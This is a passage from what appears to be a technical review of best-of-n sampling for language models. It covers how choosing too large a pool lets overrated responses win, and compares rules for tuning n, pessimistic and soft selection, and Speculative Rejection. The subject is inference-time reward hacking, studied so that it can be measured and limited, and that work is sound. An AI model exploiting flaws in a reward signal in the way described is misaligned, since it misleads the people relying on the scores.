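The same pool can be used for every n, but the estimates get much less precise as n grows. About 95% of the responses that best-of-256 returns come from the top 1.2% of the ranking, and few logged responses rank that high. At n = 256, the weighted outcomes on 3,973 logged problems carried as much information as about 25 ordinary ones. With OASST as the selector, the 95% confidence intervals at that n were between 22.5 and 36.4 points wide. The narrowest, Qwen's, was 15 times as wide as the 1.5-point loss that needs to be detected.

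### Two rules for picking n

The simpler of the two proposed rules picks the n with the highest estimated value. Like best-of-n itself, this rule tends to select overestimates, and the estimates for large n are the noisiest.

The more cautious rule, which the paper calls Safe Improvement, first calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single answer:

lower bound = estimated improvement − c × standard error.

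The rule picks the n with the highest lower bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. The researchers set c by simulation so that the bounds for all values of n hold together with 95% probability. With enough data, the rule should therefore have at most a 5% chance of choosing an n that is worse than no selection.

Both rules chose n from the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. Each of 100 trials revealed the outcome of one randomly chosen response to each of the 3,973 problems, and the chosen n was then evaluated on the 1,319 test problems. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with a single answer, in percentage points. Figures in brackets give the share of trials in which the chosen n lowered accuracy, if any did.

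| Reward model and reference model | Always n = 256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| OASST, Llama | −0.51 (100%) | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| OASST, Qwen | −1.50 (100%) | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Skywork, Gemma | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Skywork, Llama | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

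The cautious rule avoided most of the harm but gave up some of the gain when the reward model was good. With Llama and Qwen, it still chose a harmful n more than twice as often as the intended limit of 5%. For these two models, the confidence intervals at the largest n were too narrow and contained the true value only 85% to 88% of the time. Allowing n = 512 as well raised the rate of harmful choices to 24% for Llama and 33% for Qwen. A team using the rule should exclude values of n for which the estimate depends on only a handful of logged responses.

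Surprisingly, using the predictor alone, without any correction from real outcomes, gave better values of n than either rule in five of the six settings. Its estimates at n = 256 were off by 1.3 to 9.7 points, but the error was nearly the same at every n, so it hardly affected which n looked best. Relying on the predictor alone is still unsafe. In a simulation where it overrated the same rare, bad responses as the reward model, using it alone led to a median choice of n = 256 and did worse than no selection in every trial. The corrected estimates led to a median choice of n = 4 or n = 8, depending on the rule, and achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

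### Tuning n with every candidate judged

An earlier method avoids most of this noise by using much more information. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduced HedgeTune, which starts from a set of responses that all have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the n at which one more candidate would neither raise nor lower average quality. If q(u) is the true quality at percentile u, this condition is

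∫ q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + n·log u changes from negative to positive at the percentile u = e^(−1/n), which is the 94th percentile when n = 16. Adding a 17th candidate makes responses above that percentile more likely to be selected and those below it less likely. At the peak, the resulting gain and loss in quality cancel out.

The quality curve can have both a peak and a trough, so the theorem the search relies on, which allows at most one or the other for any true reward, is too strong. Suppose that only the answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and those in the top 0.1% are right. Accuracy is then 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 7% at n = 30 and 63% at n = 1,000. The curve does have a single peak if true quality rises and then falls along the ranking. A team with fully judged pools can avoid the issue by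 calculating the whole curve instead of solving for one point on it.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on the public data from Coste and colleagues, which contains 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A gold reward model supplied the true scores. In the runs where the gold score peaked and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. In a later presentation, they reported that tuning also reduced overoptimization on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two difficult question-answering tests.

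HedgeTune can also set the strength of "soft" best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favors high scores. In a simulated case where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. A single setting may not suit several goals. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied soft selection to models that turn images and instructions into physical actions, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

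The main obstacle to using HedgeTune is the number of judgments it needs. Judging all 512 responses to each of the 3,973 GSM8K problems would take about two million judgments, compared with 3,973 for the method of Schweisthal and colleagues. This hardly matters when a program checks the answers, but it rules out human judges. HedgeTune also gives no confidence interval, so a team cannot tell whether a small peak is real.

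### When wrong answers reach the top

These methods find the peak without explaining why it exists. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer in the pool beats the highest-scoring wrong one. As n grows, both of these scores tend to rise, so the outcome depends more on the highest scores each group can produce and less on the group averages.

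As n grows, accuracy tends toward 100% if right answers dominate among the very highest scores, and toward zero if wrong answers do, even when the reward model does well on average. If neither group dominates, accuracy settles in between.

When both groups' scores follow normal distributions, the group with the larger spread eventually wins, and the averages matter only if the spreads are equal. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right. Right answers have an average score of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer then outscores a wrong one about 80% of the time. Best-of-n has the following accuracy:

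| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% | 73% | 76% | 76% | 71% | 63% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues found that this failure occurs when bad responses get the most extreme scores. If both standard deviations were 1, accuracy would keep rising.

This pattern appears to be common. Yano and colleagues used six leading reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

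The researchers turned the idea into a warning test that needs no correct answers. As the scores for a prompt come in, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher average as the right answers. If the lower group has the larger spread, it estimates the turning point as

n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

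Sampling stops once the pool reaches this size, but never before it has 32 candidates. The test sets a separate limit for each prompt, unlike the other two methods, which choose one n for all prompts. Stopping early also saves computation.

The main results are for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which accuracy fell especially often as n grew. On the datasets where accuracy fell, early stopping gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-n with far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising with n, early stopping did not improve it. Early stopping is most useful with a reward model like this one, so a team with a better reward model should expect a smaller benefit.

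The formula for n* is also rough. In the worked example it gives 90, where accuracy is about 70%, but accuracy peaks at 76% around n = 8 to 16. The test would still prevent the larger losses beyond n = 90. The test can also fail when correct answers are rare. If only 5% of a model's answers are right, 32 candidates contain one or two correct answers on average, which is too few to estimate the spread of their scores. The two groups that the program finds may then differ in something other than correctness, such as length.

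### Open-ended tasks

The warning test does not directly apply to tasks such as giving advice or summarizing, where responses vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. HedgeTune can handle degrees of quality, but it needs a true score for every candidate. In practice, that score comes from a stronger reward model or a language model used as a judge, so the n HedgeTune finds will be best according to that judge but not necessarily according to people.

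The method of Schweisthal and colleagues accepts any numerical outcome, including ratings and clicks. They also extend it to logs of pairwise preferences, where it estimates the win rate against the reference model, though they did not test this version on GSM8K. This version requires the two responses in each pair to be independent samples, with the first drawn from the model that will supply the candidates. A log is no longer useful once the provider replaces that model. User feedback is also difficult to use because people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

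A team that can still collect judgments can more simply run best-of-n at a few values of n and have people judge the answers it selects. With 3,973 yes-or-no judgments at one value of n, the standard error is at most 0.8 points. For Qwen at n = 256, the estimate from the same number of logged outcomes had a standard error of nearly 6 points.

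## Inference-time pessimism and other changes to the selection rule

Tuning n limits overoptimization, but best-of-n still returns the top-scoring candidate. Some researchers think this selection rule is at fault and have proposed more cautious replacements. Others have proved that the rule is close to optimal when n is chosen well. The two sides' theorems don't contradict each other because they assume different goals for selection.

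### The case against the top score

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against best-of-n. They judge a method by its expected true reward, the average score a perfect judge would give to the responses it returns. True and proxy scores both lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, which is 1 in the formulas below.

Their results depend on two quantities. The reward model's squared error, ε², is the average squared difference between proxy and true scores over the reference model's responses. The coverage coefficient, C, compares the reference model with an ideal model whose quality the method tries to match, and a higher C means poorer coverage. If the ideal model gives only excellent responses, and one in 100 of the reference model's responses is excellent, then C is 100.

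No method that can only sample and score is safe from these two problems. For any such method, Huang and colleagues can construct a case in which its expected true reward is lower than the ideal model's by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²). For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that

shortfall ≤ C/n + √(n·ε²).

The C/n term accounts for good responses that a small pool misses and shrinks as n grows. The √(n·ε²) term accounts for the reward model's errors and grows with n.

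An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose ε is 0.01. The reward model could be off by 0.01 on every response, which would hardly matter. It could also be exactly right on 99% of responses and overrate the other 1% by 0.1, which gives the same average squared error. If the overrated responses score highest, best-of-100 finds at least one of them 63% of the time and loses up to 0.1, or √(100 × 0.01²), by returning it.

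With the best possible n, the two terms balance at a shortfall of about the cube root of C·ε², while the limit for all methods is the square root of C·ε². If a better reward model reduces ε by a factor of 1,000, the limit also falls by a factor of 1,000, but the guarantee for best-of-n improves only by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues also found cases in which best-of-n does this badly at every n, so a better proof could not close the gap. They attribute the gap to the double role of n, since finding rare good responses requires a large pool, but the only protection against the reward model's errors is to keep the pool small.

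However, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit if the ideal model makes no response more than about C times as likely as the reference model does. Tasks where every answer is either right or wrong meet this condition.

### How inference-time pessimism works

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses separate settings for searching and for caution. The number of samples, n, can be as large as the budget allows, and a parameter β controls how strongly the method distrusts high scores. It works as follows:

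1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, score − t)/β over the candidates is exactly 1. This expression is a candidate's weight.
3. Calculate the largest weight that any response could have, M = (maximum score − t)/β.
4. Draw new candidates one at a time and accept each with a probability of its weight divided by M. Return the first one accepted. If n candidates go by without an acceptance, return one more sample.

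If four candidates score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0. M is 6, so the method accepts a response like the first with probability 1/2, a response like the second with probability 1/6, and never accepts one like the other two. With β = 0.5, the threshold drops just below zero, and the method is about a third as likely to accept the worst candidate as the best.

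A response's weight is the factor by which the method multiplies its probability. It can reach n under best-of-n, but here it cannot exceed M, which is roughly 1/β or less. Drawing more samples therefore no longer increases the damage an overrated response can do.

Huang and colleagues derive the weights from the RLHF objective, but replace the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model with a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty grows with the factor by which a response's probability is raised, rather than with the logarithm of that factor, so it discourages large boosts to rare responses much more strongly. Reinforcement learning researchers use "pessimism" to mean this kind of distrust of estimates where data are scarce.

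With the best β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), the same order as the lower limit for any method. But the best β depends on ε and C, and a team normally knows neither, so it has to tune β instead of n.

### What the experiments found

The main tests used GSM8K, 512 harder problems from the MATH dataset, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly picked random subsets to simulate many runs. The table shows their GSM8K results with a weak reward model, OASST, and a stronger one, ArmoRM. Entries are percentage changes from the reference model's accuracy, with standard errors of 0.9 to 2.0.

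| Reference model | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Llama-3-3B | OASST | −4.4% | +5.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | ArmoRM | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak reward model, pessimism turned a loss into a small gain. With the stronger one, it did no better than best-of-n, and for Mistral it lost much of the improvement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too conservative when the reward model is reliable at the top of its range.

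The comparison also favors pessimism because the table uses the best β for each setting but fixes n at 8,192, far beyond where best-of-n with OASST peaks. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods performed similarly when n was properly tuned. The experiments therefore show that pessimism protects performance when n is much too large.

The experiments were also a weak test of the main theoretical claim. All three question sets have right and wrong answers, an exceptional case in which the theory predicts that tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as any method. The one open-ended test used 128 AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and its results were too noisy to separate the methods.

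### The reply: optimal for win rate

Sriraman and Block dispute the choice of objective. Block also worked on the earlier paper, so he is partly revising his own conclusion. The two researchers point out that people who compare responses never supply a true numerical reward, and that papers mostly report win rates. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which response best-of-n selects.

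They therefore measure the reward model by its pairwise error, ε_pw, which is how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random responses from the reference model. Success is the win rate against one fresh sample. Up to a constant, they proved that best-of-n falls short of an ideal model's win rate by at most

n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + missed share.

The missed share is the part of the ideal model's output that best-of-n cannot reach because n is too small. Suppose the ideal model gives a particular answer 30% of the time, and the reference model gives it once in 1,000 attempts. To match the ideal model, a method must make this answer 300 times as likely. A method that can multiply probabilities by at most 64 produces it no more than 6.4% of the time, so it misses at least 23.6 percentage points. In the bound, the multiplier is n divided by log(1/ε_pw), which is somewhat smaller than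 n.

The other term covers the reward model's errors, and it grows with n because best-of-n can make a misjudged response up to n times as likely. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses is of a worthless type that the reward model scores above everything else, and that it ranks all other responses correctly. It then gets 99.8% of random pairs right. But best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever the pool contains one, which has probability

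1 − 0.999^n.

This is 6.2% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000.

Sriraman and Block also proved that no method limited to sampling and scoring can guarantee a better trade-off between the two terms, apart from the logarithmic factor, so tuned best-of-n is optimal in this sense. They constructed cases in which the pessimistic rule, even with its best β, has a win-rate shortfall arbitrarily many times larger than that of a simpler rule described below.

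Optimality in this sense still allows real differences in practice. In the example, log(1/ε_pw) is about 6. Without its constant, the bound allows errors to lower the win rate by nearly 80 points at n = 64, but they actually lower it by about six. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it does not show how close best-of-n comes to the best possible result with real reward models.

The result is also harder to apply when the opponent is a stronger model, as in many public benchmarks. Sriraman and Block extend it to other opponents, but the error term then grows with the maximum, over responses, of the ratio of the opponent's probability to the reference model's. For long texts from two different models, that ratio could be enormous.

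### Choosing at random from the top

Even with optimal tuning, best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a small change, which is to return a random candidate from the top n/M by score (rounded up) instead of the top one. With n = 64 and M = 16, the method picks among the four highest-scoring candidates.

This rule limits the effect of an error. A response type with probability p appears about n·p times in a pool of n candidates, and each appearance has at most an M/n chance of being returned. The chance of returning that type is therefore at most M·p, which doesn't depend on n. If worthless responses have probability p = 1/1,000 and M = 16, the chance of returning one is at most 1.6%, whether the pool holds 64 candidates or a million.

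The table applies both rules to the example. The win rates are against one fresh sample, according to a judge who recognizes the worthless type.

| Rule | Returns a worthless response | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 3.2% | 93.9% |
| Best-of-64 | 6.2% | 92.4% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 36.8% |
| Random pick from the top 4 of 64 | 1.6% | 94.7% |
| Random pick from the top 63 of 1,000 | 1.6% | 95.3% |

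At both pool sizes, the new rule slightly beats best-of-32, which is about the best that ordinary best-of-n can do here. With a flawless reward model, the new rule would do worse, because a random pick from the top four of 64 would win 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64.

M still needs tuning. If the worthless type made up one in 100 responses instead of one in 1,000, the rule with M = 16 would return it 16% of the time when the pool is large. Setting M equal to n gives ordinary best-of-n, and M = 1 gives a random candidate. Choosing M from data is much the same problem that Schweisthal and colleagues studied for n. Sriraman and Block themselves expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where performance doesn't need to hold up at every n.

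### Soft best-of-n

Other rules also give lower-scoring candidates a chance but let that chance depend on the scores themselves. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) sets the probability of returning candidate i to

e^(r_i/λ) / (e^(r_1/λ) + … + e^(r_n/λ)),

where r_i is its proxy score and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ makes it a random pick.

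As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the ideal solution of the RLHF objective. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The guarantee weakens as λ shrinks and selection becomes sharper. With λ = 0.5 and 64 candidates, the bound is about 0.02 nats. With λ = 0.1, it takes about 5,500 candidates to bring the bound down to one nat.

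The paper illustrates the rule with a model that has only three outputs. Soft best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence at every n, whereas ordinary best-of-n needed about 50 samples to do so. The test used the true reward, so it provides little evidence about overoptimization.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, studied soft selection with a faulty proxy. In both their theory and their experiments, it reduced overoptimization, and it helped most when the proxy was poor. Their measure of the proxy's error depends on the temperature:

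error = λ · log(average of e^(squared error/λ)).

When the temperature λ is high, this measure is the average squared error. As λ approaches zero, it becomes the largest squared error on any response. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except for one response in 1,000, which it overrates by 1. The measure is 0.0017 at λ = 1 and 0.31 at λ = 0.1, so a rare mistake counts more when selection is sharper.

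*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adds a second control, the temperature of the reference model, and reports less overoptimization on mathematics and on questions about images.

### Regularized best-of-n

Soft best-of-n still relies entirely on the reward model's scores. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add information from the candidates themselves. Their rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

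proxy score + γ × average similarity to the candidates in the pool.

A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A response that resembles few of the others is unusual for the reference model, so the reward model is more likely to score it wrongly. For example, a candidate with a score of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.3 loses to one with a score of 0.8 and an average similarity of 0.7 if γ, the weight on average similarity, is above 0.25.

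Jinnai and colleagues found that penalizing improbable responses directly, as a KL penalty does, usually did not improve on best-of-n, although it seems more natural. The probability of a text depends on its exact wording, so a KL penalty treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated events even though they mean the same thing. The penalty also varied from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses to one question about Broadway actors, enough to outweigh any difference in reward.

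The experiments used two language models to generate up to 128 candidates and three weak proxies to rank them. The proxies' rankings correlated only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of the gold reward model, Eurus. The regularized rule earned higher gold scores than best-of-n in a wide range of settings on AlpacaFarm prompts and Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. It also chose better training data for DPO.

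A preference for typical answers also puts a correct answer at a disadvantage when most candidates share a mistake, because the correct answer gets a smaller similarity bonus. The rule suits a pool of mostly acceptable responses with a few strange ones, but it is a poor fit for hard problems that the model rarely solves.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* gives a theoretical reason for such bonuses and penalties. Adding one corresponds to maximizing the worst-case reward over a set of possible errors in the proxy. The paper also tests a simpler rule, regularizing by response length, that did better than the earlier regularized methods. Much of what these rules correct may therefore be the familiar bias toward length.

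### Best-of-Tails

All of these rules apply the same degree of caution to every prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it prompt by prompt. Their method gives each candidate the weight

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where r is the proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns a candidate with a probability proportional to its weight. As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight increases linearly with the score, much as it does in the pessimistic method. The table shows the chance of returning each of the four earlier candidates with λ = 0.1.

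| Rule | Score 0.7 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n | 86% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 1.5 | 47% | 29% | 15% | 9% |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 2 | 38% | 29% | 19% | 14% |

To choose α, the method looks at the highest scores in the pool, usually the top √n. The Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values, turns them into a number κ that is large when many candidates crowd near the maximum score. Then

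α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts in the main tests. Crowding near the top makes the method more cautious. If high scores are rare, the method pursues them more aggressively.

Hsu and colleagues compared the rules on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, using three language models, four reward models and pools of up to 1,024 candidates. With best-of-n and soft best-of-n, accuracy often peaked and then declined as the pool grew. Pessimism avoided the decline, but its accuracy stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached a higher accuracy than pessimism. It showed the same pattern on AlpacaFarm with a reward model as the judge.

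The pessimistic baseline may have been weaker than the original method. Hsu and colleagues' formula for it uses weights proportional to the score and omits the threshold t. On the four example candidates, this formula gives the worst one a 12% chance of being selected, while the original method with β = 0.1 never accepts it. If the experiments used the formula as written, the baseline would be expected to stop improving early.

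Many candidates may score near the maximum because the question is easy and most answers are right, or because the reward model overrates a common kind of bad answer. κ can be the same in both cases, so the scores can't always be used to tell them apart. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, which covers much of the range that teams use in practice.

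### When rare errors are costly

The choice between these rules depends partly on whether the severity of a bad response matters. A win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as one loss each, while expected reward weights the dangerous answer by the harm it does.

Suppose the one-in-1,000 type from the earlier example is harmful instead of worthless, with a true value of −100, while ordinary responses are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The win rate is unchanged and still peaks near n = 31. But expected reward peaks at n = 2, and by n = 4 it is slightly lower than with no selection. Choosing at random from the top n/M responses does not remove the conflict between the two measures, because the M that maximizes win rate is also far too high for expected reward.

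Sriraman and Block prove a general version of this point. If true rewards are unbounded, a reward model can have a pairwise error close to zero while the loss in expected reward is arbitrarily large. They do not consider this a serious objection in most open-ended tasks, because nobody has measured the values involved. Preference data does not provide figures such as −100, and a reward model trained on pairs cannot learn them.

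That is reasonable for choosing between two drafts of an email. It is less convincing for medical advice or for code that an agent will run, where people can often tell that one error is far worse than another even if they can't say exactly how much worse. High average accuracy offers little reassurance there, because Gui and colleagues found that a reward model's overall correlation with quality affects only the n at which harm appears, not whether it can appear.

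Expected reward reveals the danger, but the pessimistic method would not remove it. In the example, the harmful type alone contributes more than 10 to the average squared error, on a scale where ordinary responses differ by at most 1. With an error that large, Huang and colleagues' guarantee is too weak to be useful. Every rule in this section relies on the same high score for the harmful response, and even an ensemble helps only if some of its members score that response lower. A team worried about such errors needs to check for them separately before selection begins.

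## Speculative Rejection and the cost of sampling

The selection rules compared so far all need a pool of finished candidates, which takes a lot of compute to generate. Training a model to imitate the selected responses removes the need for this pool at inference but changes the model's weights. A team that wants to keep the reference model unchanged has to reduce the compute used for sampling, scoring or both.

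### Tokens, scoring, memory and waiting

Sampling 64 candidates of 512 tokens each requires generating 32,768 tokens. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 5 × 10^14 operations to generate all 64 candidates.

Scoring the answers can take as many operations as generating them, or more, because a reward model also performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. If a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, scoring takes about four times as many operations as generation. Scoring is still relatively fast because the reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, while the language model has to produce them one after another.

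Memory limits how many candidates a GPU can generate at once. The GPU stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. For Llama-3-8B at the usual 16-bit precision, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. The pool of 64 therefore needs about 4.3 gigabytes by the end, in addition to 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. The cache grows with the responses, so much of the memory is unused early on.

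Waiting time grows much more slowly than the token count. If one GPU has room for all 64 candidates, it generates them in parallel, in 512 steps instead of 32,768. With a small batch, most of each step is spent loading the model's weights from memory, and they need to be loaded only once for all the candidates. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes the waiting time of best-of-n as largely unaffected by n, given enough GPUs.

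*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why larger batches take longer on a busy server. Some candidates may have to queue before the server can start them, each step slows down a little as more texts share it, and the batch isn't complete until its longest response is. If response lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the longest of 64 responses has about 734 tokens on average, so the user waits almost 50% longer than for a typical single answer.

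Even when users don't wait long for a response, generating 64 candidates takes up memory and processing time that the server could otherwise use for other users. Sun and colleagues put the practical range of n at 4 to 128. They note that matching the best trained models may take between 1,000 and 60,000 candidates, which would need dozens or hundreds of GPUs.

### How Speculative Rejection works

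Speculative Rejection, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, stops generating weak candidates before they are finished. It relies on the reward model's score for an unfinished text being a useful guide to the final score.

One example in the Speculative Rejection paper is a prompt asking how to hack into a bank account. A response that begins by refusing scored 2.92 while unfinished and 8.19 when complete. A response that starts to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50, so the refusal ranked higher at both points.

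The refusal was the best of 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers had scored after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every candidate that scored below 2.92 at the early point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and returned exactly the same answer. But a program can't know in advance which early score belongs to the eventual winner, so it needs a rule that works without this information:

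1. Start many more candidates than the GPU could finish, in some cases thousands.
2. Generate until memory is nearly full.
3. Score every unfinished text with the reward model and stop the lowest-scoring fraction, α. Finished responses keep their final scores.
4. Continue the remaining candidates in the memory this frees, and repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever memory runs short.
5. Return the finished response with the highest score.

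Suppose a simplified version with fixed checkpoints starts 64 candidates that would each run to 512 tokens, and drops half of those remaining at 128, 256 and 384 tokens. It saves the computation needed to finish the dropped candidates.

| Stage | Candidates writing | New tokens | Tokens in memory at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–128 | 64 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Tokens 129–256 | 32 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
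| Tokens 257–384 | 16 | 2,048 | 6,144 |
| Tokens 385–512 | 8 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 15,360 | |

The total is 15,360 tokens instead of 32,768, or 53% fewer. Scoring also takes less compute, even though the reward model runs four times. If each run starts from the beginning of the text, the reward model processes 26,624 tokens, compared with 32,768 for ordinary best-of-64.

The memory saving is larger still, because the cache never holds more than 8,192 tokens, a quarter of what best-of-64 needs at its peak. Speculative Rejection uses that room to start more candidates. With the same 32,768-token peak as best-of-64, it could start 1,024 candidates and drop half each time memory fills up, which would happen after 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. Sixty-four candidates would reach the full 512. This generates 98,304 tokens in total, three times as many as best-of-64, but begins with 16 times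 as many candidates. Generation still takes 512 steps, so the wait is similar apart from the extra scoring and the larger early batches.

### What one GPU achieved

The tests used prompts from AlpacaFarm and three older language models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Speculative Rejection ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. With ordinary best-of-n, the researchers could complete at most 120 candidates on one such GPU. They then doubled n repeatedly up to 3,840, which would take 32 GPUs to run at the same speed.

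With Llama-3-8B and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward of Speculative Rejection in a similar time. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter responses leave fewer chances to reject candidates. A lower α gave higher rewards because fewer good candidates were lost, but it made the method slightly slower.

Part of the measured gain may come from better software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient generation program for their own method but used a standard library function for best-of-n. In a further test, which scored text by its average log-probability under the language model itself, Speculative Rejection used 77 times less GPU time than best-of-3,840 with Mistral-7B, 31 times less with Llama-3-8B and 12 times less with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers attribute some of the surprisingly high Mistral figure to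 the library's inefficient handling of that model.

They also checked quality with a judge that had played no part in the selection. GPT-4-Turbo compared responses chosen with another reward model, ArmoRM, against those of best-of-120:

| Language model | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

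Speculative Rejection has a slightly higher average win rate than best-of-n, 66.2% against 62.9%. Its 14-point lead with Llama-3-8B is odd, since a close imitation of best-of-n should do about as well as the original. Length doesn't explain the lead, which grows to 20 points after correcting for length. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about five points, so chance may account for some of the difference. Repeated scoring may also favor responses that are good throughout over those that only end with a high score, but the experiment doesn't test this.

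Making a large pool affordable also brings a team sooner to the values of n at which overoptimization sets in.

### How well early scores predict final ones

Sun and colleagues measured the correlation between partial and final scores separately for each of 100 prompts. They found a positive correlation and describe it as substantial, but they expect it to vary between prompts, so one rejection rate won't suit every prompt equally well.

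*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematical reasoning with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the finished text. The score of a step's first 32 tokens had a correlation of more than 0.78 with the score of the complete step, and with 64 tokens the correlation was above 0.9. These figures can't be applied to Speculative Rejection, because a reasoning step is much shorter than a whole response and 64 tokens may be most of the step.

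The same paper offers a simple model that shows why the share of the text matters. If every token made an independent contribution of similar size to the final score, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens would be

√(τ/L).

In the simple model, a partial response's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score after a quarter of the response, and 0.8 after 64% of it. Real scores can correlate more strongly. Scores at the halfway point of a step explained 63% of the variation in final scores with one reward model and 72% with another. These are correlations of about 0.79 and 0.85, compared with the 0.71 that the simple model predicts.

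Even a weak correlation between early and final scores can be enough for a cautious cut. If scores in the pool of 64 are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.5 after 128 tokens, the eventual winner is about 2.3 standard deviations above average at the end, and its early score is about 1.2 above average, give or take 0.9. It therefore survives the first halving about nine times in ten. Cutting 1,024 candidates in half after only 32 of 512 tokens is riskier, because the correlation would be 0.25 and the winner would be lost about one time in five.

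Cheshmi and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the chance of dropping the best of N candidates:

(N − 1) · exp(−Δ²/(4σ²)),

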